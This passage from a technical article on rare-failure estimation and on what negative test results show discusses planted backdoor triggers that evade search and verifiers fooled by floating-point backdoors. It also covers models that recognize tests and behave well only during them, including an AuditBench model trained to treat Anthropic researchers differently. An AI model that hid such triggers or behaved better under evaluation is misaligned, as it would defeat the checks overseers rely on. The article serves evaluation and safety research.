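| Liu and colleagues | A story model, Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | About 10^-5 to 4 × 10^-2 | About 2 times with the best groupings |
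| *Rare Event Analysis* | A story model with 8 million weights | Only as far as plain sampling reaches | No hits below about 10^-5 in Yang and colleagues' tests |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, their base models | The worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries | Forecasts for 10 to 900 times as many queries as tested |

The smallest known probabilities are themselves uncertain. At a probability of 10^-9, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the standard error is about 48% of the estimate.

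The checks are also much weaker for larger models. The only methods checked near 10^-9 ran on models with at most 2.6 billion weights, and the failures tested were mostly simple, such as whether a certain token appears. Liu and colleagues' jailbreak tests on Llama used failures with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, and plain sampling handles most of that range well. Nobody has checked an estimate of 10^-9 for a complicated failure in a leading chatbot, because plain sampling would take too much computation.

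### The reference distribution

Changing the distribution of inputs can greatly change an estimate. When Eshra and colleagues built prompts from the embeddings of Nemotron Nano, an open model from Nvidia, the model wrote over-long replies to 54.5% of them. With prompts built from a small Qwen model's embeddings, the figure was 0.93%. Both figures can be correct, but neither predicts how often users will see the problem, because users don't write prompts this way. Eshra and colleagues present them only as a standard for comparing models.

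Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption might hold for a while in a small trial with real users, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. A forecast for ordinary jailbreaks therefore doesn't cover a new kind of jailbreak.

A model might behave well only while it is being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest checking for this by estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution of inputs wide enough to include, at some tiny probability, anything the model might meet in use. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that a harmless model couldn't trigger it by accident. The estimator would probably have to be accurate at probabilities far below any that researchers have checked.

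### Why an isolated trigger defeats these methods

Splitting and extrapolation also need partial signals, meaning near misses that score higher than ordinary inputs and lead towards the failure. Two networks that fail on exactly the same inputs show how much this matters. The first takes ten numbers between 0 and 1 and computes

$$h(x) = \max_i |x_i - 0.7| - 0.0005.$$

It fails if all ten numbers are within 0.0005 of 0.7, which has a probability of 10^-30. Splitting can estimate this probability because inputs closer to the target always have a lower h. It needs 30 levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. In the ideal case, 27,000 particles per level, or 810,000 in total, are enough for 10% accuracy. Plain sampling would need 10^32 samples for the same accuracy.

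The second network is the ten-dimensional toy network from the section on gradient attacks. It fails on the same inputs, but h is exactly 0.5 unless all ten numbers are within 0.001 of 0.7. All 27,000 particles will therefore have the same score, so there is no top 10% to keep, and copying particles at random gets the search no closer to the failure. The failure probability is the same in both networks, but only the first has scores that splitting can use to move toward the failure.

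A failure doesn't have to be nearly impossible for this to happen. Suppose a planted word appears in one message out of ten million and always causes a failure, but nothing else about the message brings the model closer to failing. At ChatGPT's scale, that would mean 250 failures a day. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 0.01% chance of containing the word. If it doesn't, the ten highest elicitation probabilities all come from ordinary messages, and the fitted line predicts only how ordinary messages behave. It misses the true curve's jump to 1 at about ten million queries.

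Importance sampling could easily measure this failure if the proposal included the word, but someone would have to find the word first. Sampling activations instead doesn't reliably help. If the word pushes the activations in a direction that ordinary messages never do, a distribution fitted to ordinary messages gives that direction almost no probability. Parulekar and Liu note that the sampler may also count activations that no real text produces.

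Many trained backdoors are less isolated than this, because part of the trigger sometimes sets them off. Splitting might work on these backdoors if the score responds to the partial trigger, but a backdoor that checks a signature doesn't respond to a partly correct one.

A failure's probability can sometimes be estimated even when there is no way to find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is 256 bits long. No practical search can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives an estimated probability of 2^-256, or about 10^-77. This works because we know what the program computes. For a trained language model, someone would first have to work out which parts of the calculation can safely be treated as random. QLD's overestimates show that a plausible assumption of independence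 can lead to inaccurate estimates even in a one-layer model.

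## What does a negative result from each method license?

If a complete search finishes without finding a failure, it supports the claim that no input in the searched region causes one. A random sample with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate. We can conclude very little from a failed attack unless we know how often the same attack succeeds when a failure exists.

### Complete search and rounding errors

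If a complete verifier finishes without finding a counterexample, we can conclude that none exists in the stated region for the stated property. This conclusion holds only if the verifier is sound and the deployed network computes the same function as the one the verifier analyzed.

Rounding can make those two functions differ. Proofs treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but a computer stores each one with limited precision and rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 is 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 is 1. Different programs and processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

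Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to find counterexamples to properties that a verifier had reported as proved. They ran Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier on two small image classifiers, one for digits and one for photographs, and followed three steps for each image:

1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just prove that the network is safe around it.
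2. Use the verifier to find the input in the region where the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels of that input, keeping any that shrink the lead, until rounding errors tip the network into a wrong answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five standard ways of running the network, and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast way of computing the network's layers, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

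Ordinary proofs are wrong much less often than this, because the first step chooses images at the edge of what the verifier can prove. If the correct class has a large lead throughout the region, errors of this size usually can't change the answer. A tester can get some protection by requiring a larger lead than necessary, or by verifying a slightly larger region. But Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, since a network can contain layers that magnify rounding errors. CROWN's looser bounds happened to give it some protection, and it proved none of the 32 darkened digit images safe, but Jia and Rinard fooled it too when they designed the network themselves.

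A more reliable remedy is to restrict every activation to multiples of one fixed number and every weight to multiples of another. Because these steps are coarse, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error completely. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function, but researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

A verifier can also handle its own rounding perfectly and still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with backdoors that respond to the machine instead of the input. A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network's h is 0.5 for every input, and someone adds the term

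$$\big((16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216\big) - 1.$$

This term is 0 in exact arithmetic, so a proof that the network is safe is correct there, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is −1, so h is −0.5 and the network fails on every input. Szász and colleagues exploited differences in precision and the order of operations, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch, so this matters most when the network comes from someone the tester doesn't trust.

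### Errors by verifiers

In the main track of the 2026 verification competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. Of the 1,135 incorrect answers, 955 came from Agate, whose counterexamples were corrupted. The other 12 tools gave 180 incorrect answers and 24,126 correct ones, an error rate of 0.7%. NeuralSAT gave 94 of the 180 and nnenum gave 58, while α,β-CROWN made one error in 3,165 answers.

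These figures are hard to translate into a probability that a given proof is false. Ladner and colleagues count missing counterexamples as errors, so in some cases the tool correctly reported a failure but didn't give a valid counterexample. The count also leaves out any false proof that no other tool refuted.

The competition's stricter rules for counterexamples don't remove the rounding problem either. The organizers check every submitted input with a fixed version of one program, so the verdicts are reproducible. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one implementation and invalid in another.

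Proof-producing verifiers address bugs in the search itself. They output a record that a separate, much simpler program can check. For example, suppose a verifier rules out a case because it requires both x ≥ 0.7 and x ≤ 0.5. It can record that adding the two constraints gives

$$(x - 0.7) + (0.5 - x) \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -0.2 \ge 0,$$

which is impossible. The checker only has to do the addition for each case and confirm that the cases cover the whole region. It doesn't have to repeat the search or trust the solver. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods of this kind work only with a specific verifier, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal. A checked proof would still be about the mathematical network unless the checker also modeled the deployed arithmetic.

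### The gap between the property and the harm

A correct proof may also cover too little. For an image classifier, the property to be proved is usually that its answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than ε, a limit chosen in advance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues argue in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that a single value of ε hides important differences. Suppose a verifier proves that two classifiers each meet this property on 90% of test images at ε = 0.03. One might fail on most of those images at 0.031, while the other withstands changes of 0.1.

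An image's critical ε is the largest change for which the network's answer provably stays correct. In 12 digit classifiers, critical ε values did not differ significantly between training images and new ones. This suggests that results on a sample of images can indicate how a network will do on similar images, but each proof covers only the region around one image.

Proving robustness for a larger ε doesn't solve this problem, because people rarely care about ε itself. A passenger in a self-driving car wants it to recognize a stop sign half hidden by a branch, and a region of small pixel changes doesn't include that image. The properties that Katz and colleagues verified for aircraft networks are closer to the real concern, because they describe the position of another aircraft. But a proof that the network advises "strong right" doesn't show that the sensors measured that position correctly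 or that turning right avoids a collision.

The gap is wider for language models. The certificates for GPT-2 cover tiny changes to embeddings, which no user can make by typing. A proof that a model never writes a certain keyword would cover real outputs, but the model could still give dangerous instructions without using that keyword. A verifier can't check that the certified region covers the inputs the system will receive, or that every harmful output violates the property, so someone has to argue for both separately.

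### Random sampling: an upper limit

Random sampling can cover the inputs people actually send, but it gives a weaker conclusion. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 3,000 draws, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would find a failure more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The toy network from the first section fails on exactly 0.1% of inputs, so it passes all 3,000 random tests about 5% of the time.

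The upper limit on the failure rate shrinks only in proportion to the number of draws. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million draws without a failure, and that rate would still mean thousands of failures a day at ChatGPT's scale.

The formula also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the test records failures at half their true rate, so the upper limit on the true rate doubles to 0.2%. If the judge's detection rate is unknown, the test gives an upper limit only on the rate of failures the judge can recognize.

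The draws have to be independent too. Suppose a tester gets 3,000 replies by sending each of 30 random prompts 100 times. If each prompt causes a failure either always or never, the repetitions add no information and the test has only 30 useful draws. Finding no failures then shows only that at most about 9.5% of prompts cause them.

Developers can also break this assumption by reusing a test. If they train the model to handle a prompt it failed on and then rerun the same 3,000 prompts, a clean result mostly shows that the training worked on those prompts. They need a fresh sample to get a new limit.

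Sampling can also extend proofs about individual inputs to the source they came from. If a verifier proves that a classifier is safe within a chosen distance ε of each of 3,000 randomly drawn images, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of images from that source have a counterexample within ε. Testing only the 3,000 unchanged images could not support this conclusion, because it would not cover attacks that alter them. The bound applies to future images only if they come from the same source.

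### Fuzzing and residual risk

Putting a fuzzer's input count into the same formula would not give a limit on failures in real use, even if the fuzzer ran millions of inputs. Its inputs are mutations of a few seeds and don't follow the distribution of real use.

A simple fuzzer that always mutates the same seeds by the same random rules draws its inputs independently from its own distribution, so 3/n is an upper limit on the probability that its next input will fail. Researchers use the term "residual risk" for the probability that the next input reveals an undiscovered bug.

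Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates a limit on residual risk from how often the fuzzer still sees new behavior. The method comes from ecology. A biologist who has seen many species exactly once has probably missed many others, while one who has seen every species dozens of times has probably missed few. The Good-Turing estimate of the rate of new discoveries is

$$\hat U = \frac{\text{number of behaviors seen exactly once}}{\text{number of inputs run}}.$$

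A behavior here could be a line of code or a path through the program. In one example in *STADS*, the estimated chance that the next input would show a new behavior was 7 × 10^-6 after 12 hours of fuzzing and 8 × 10^-7 after a day. If every bug would appear as new behavior, the chance that the next input finds a bug can't be higher than the chance that it shows a new behavior.

The estimate can be much too high for programs in which many behaviors appear together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program that enters a rarely used part of its code on the 100th run. More than a thousand lines or blocks of code appear for the first time in that single run, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is useless as a probability. Their correction counts runs instead of behaviors:

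$$\hat m = \frac{\text{number of runs containing a behavior seen exactly once}}{\text{number of runs}}.$$

In the same example, this gives 3/100 = 0.03. On eight real programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. A tester who waited for the Good-Turing estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would waste seven times as much time as one who used the corrected estimate.

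Fuzzers that learn from their results cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, the program crashes on the word "bird". A fuzzer that changes one letter at a time cannot turn "aaaa" into "bird" in one step. Once it has found and kept "bira", its next mutation of that word has a 1 in 104 chance of causing the crash. The earlier clean runs had a lower chance of failing, so counting them makes the current risk look smaller than it is.

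In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate the residual risk in adaptive ones, a problem they call adaptive bias. An engineer who relies on these estimators may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk. The paper introduces estimators that correct for the bias.

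Researchers developed these methods for ordinary software, where a bug often lies in code that the tests haven't run. This assumption fits neural networks less well. In the rewritten toy network from the section on gradient attacks, a few dozen random inputs turn on every ReLU several times. If "behavior" means a ReLU turning on, the estimated chance of finding a new behavior is therefore zero, although the network fails on one input in a thousand. A fuzzer that recorded combinations of active ReLUs would at least count this failure as new.

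Even a good estimate describes only the search that produced it. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a security assessor can use it to estimate the risk from an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method. We learn even less from a stopping rule. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* gives the example of stopping when a campaign covers fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. That is a sensible way to decide when more fuzzing is a poor use of time, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the number of remaining bugs.

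### What a failed attack changes

Gradient attacks and learned red-teaming also adapt to what they find, and they usually come with no estimate of residual risk. If one of these searches finds nothing, we can report only that it didn't find a failure with the starting points, judge and budget we used. To conclude anything about the model, we need the search's detection rate, d, which is how often it finds a failure when one exists.

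If π is our probability that a failure exists before the search, Bayes' rule gives the probability after the search finds nothing:

$$P(\text{failure exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

The text attack ARCA found 11.1% of the solutions that brute force had shown to exist in GPT-2. If we start with even odds, a negative result from a search this weak gives

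$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.889}{0.5 \times 0.889 + 0.5} \approx 0.47.$$

The search has barely changed our estimate. The table shows the result for other detection rates, and for a tester who starts out 90% sure that a failure exists:

| Detection rate | Probability after a negative result, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, like PGD on the planted failures in SoundnessBench | 50% | 90% |
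| 11.1%, like ARCA on GPT-2 | 47% | 89% |
| 81%, like PGD on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 16% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

How likely a failure was before the search matters as much as the search's detection rate. For a large chatbot that answers millions of unusual requests, we can reasonably start out nearly certain that some input causes a failure. Even a very good search that finds nothing then can't make it likely that no failure exists. It can still make a narrower claim likely, such as that no short question in plain English produces a particular kind of harmful reply.

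Repeating a search helps only if later runs can find failures that earlier runs missed. Suppose there is a 50% probability that a failure exists, and each run has an 11.1% chance of detecting it if it does. If the runs miss independently, the chance that ten runs all miss an existing failure is 0.889^10, or about 31%, and finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists to 24%. If every run misses the same failures, that probability falls to 47% after the first run and stays there however often we repeat the search. A different kind of search is therefore often more informative than more runs of the same one. Neither option helps against the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, for which every efficient search has a detection rate of practically zero.

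### Testing the attack on a planted failure

One way to find out whether an attack is too weak is to give it a model that certainly has a failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose such a test for image classifiers that their designers have defended against attacks:

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the allowed region and others on its edge.
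2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it separates them perfectly, every edge point is a counterexample.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, and compare its success rate with that of random search using about as many tries.

The modified network keeps most of the defense, including anything that hides or distorts gradients. If the attack can't find a failure in the modified network, we have little reason to trust its negative result on the original.

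Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses and required a success rate of at least 95%. The attacks from 11 of the original evaluations failed the test. One of them found the planted failures only 4% of the time because a programming mistake let the network's behavior change while the attack was running. After the researchers fixed the mistake and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted failures every time and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

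Another defense used a detector to reject suspicious images. The original attack had ignored the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether attacks could avoid detection and whether they could cause it. An attack that ignores the detector should have trouble with at least one of these tests. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defense's robustness from 99% to below 12%.

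Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is good enough, because two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack tried to change the network's current answer even when that answer was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the planted failures were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

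Failing the test doesn't prove an attack is useless, either. Improved attacks on four of the defenses still scored below 95%, even though they had found real failures and greatly reduced the defenses' measured robustness. The low scores suggest only that a stronger attack might find more failures.

### When do planted failures represent natural ones?

A self-test score can't simply replace d in Bayes' rule, because testers choose how hard the planted failures are to find. More inner points make Zimmermann and colleagues' test harder, and more edge points make it easier. They recommend starting with a very hard version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse. A score of 95% after this adjustment shows that the attack works on the modified network, but not that it finds 95% of natural failures.

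Planted failures are a good guide to natural ones if they are about as hard for the search to find. For a gradient attack, they should be about as wide as natural failures, and the loss around them should slope towards them about as often. For learned red-teaming, they should appear in situations that the attacker is about as likely to try, and the judge should be about as likely to recognize them. SoundnessBench fails this requirement for gradient attacks by design, because it includes only planted failures that those attacks had missed. The GPT-2 tests use an ordinary model, but their harmless target words may be easier or harder to produce than a reply that a model has learned not to give. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* expects attacks that fail on GPT-2 to fail on safety-trained models too, and treats passing the GPT-2 tests as a minimum requirement for a reliable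 attack.

The best substitute for planted failures is a set of natural failures found by another method. The 81% figure for PGD on ACAS Xu comes from such a set, because verifiers had settled every problem in it. A tester with a similar network and region can use this figure with some confidence, but it doesn't apply to text or to very different kinds of region.

No such complete list exists for large language models. Testers can instead take the failures that people have found and measure what share of them an automated search also finds. If the people and the search both miss failures that depend on unusual circumstances, this share will overstate the search's true detection rate.

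### Models that recognize a test

A model that can recognize tests may behave well only during them. This affects negative results from any method that runs the model on inputs it can recognize as tests, and running more of those inputs doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose a model recognizes a share r of the tests and never fails on them, but behaves on the rest as it does in real use. If its real failure rate is p, the rate in testing is only (1 − r)p. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the real rate is therefore about

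$$\frac{0.1\%}{1 - r}.$$

If the model recognizes 90% of the tests, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognizes 99%, the limit is about 10%, and if it recognizes every test, there is no limit.

For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to treat Anthropic's researchers differently from everyone else. Their auditing agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, so an audit can miss such a difference even when it depends on something as simple as a person's employer. Because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training leads models to treat testers differently.

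Testers can reduce the chance that a model recognizes a test by using inputs from real conversations and giving the model the same tools and instructions it has in deployment. They can also compare how it behaves on these inputs and on artificial ones. If it behaves worse on the real inputs, the artificial tests understate the risk. If it behaves the same on both, it may still have recognized both as tests.

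A complete search avoids this difficulty if the region it covers includes the inputs the model would treat as real, because the proof then applies to those inputs too. For large language models, the region usually can't include them.

### What each method permits us to claim

| Method | Claim after a negative result | Assumptions | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete search | No input in this region violates this property | The search finished, the verifier is sound, and the deployed arithmetic matches | "The model is safe" |
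| Random sampling | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/n | Independent draws from the distribution of real use, a judge that catches every failure, and a model that behaves the same in tests | "The model doesn't fail" |
| Fuzzing | The same fuzzer's next input is unlikely to reveal a failure | A failure would register as new behavior, and the estimate corrects for adaptation | "Millions of clean inputs mean a failure rate below one in a million" |
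| Gradient attack | This attack found no failure from these starting points with this loss and budget; with a known detection rate, a failure is less likely by a calculable amount | Working gradients, and a detection rate measured on similar failures | "The model is robust" |
| Learned red-teaming | This attacker and judge found no failure within this budget; with a known detection rate, a failure is less likely by a calculable amount | A detection rate measured on similar failures, and a model that behaves the same in tests | "Nobody will be able to make the model misbehave" |
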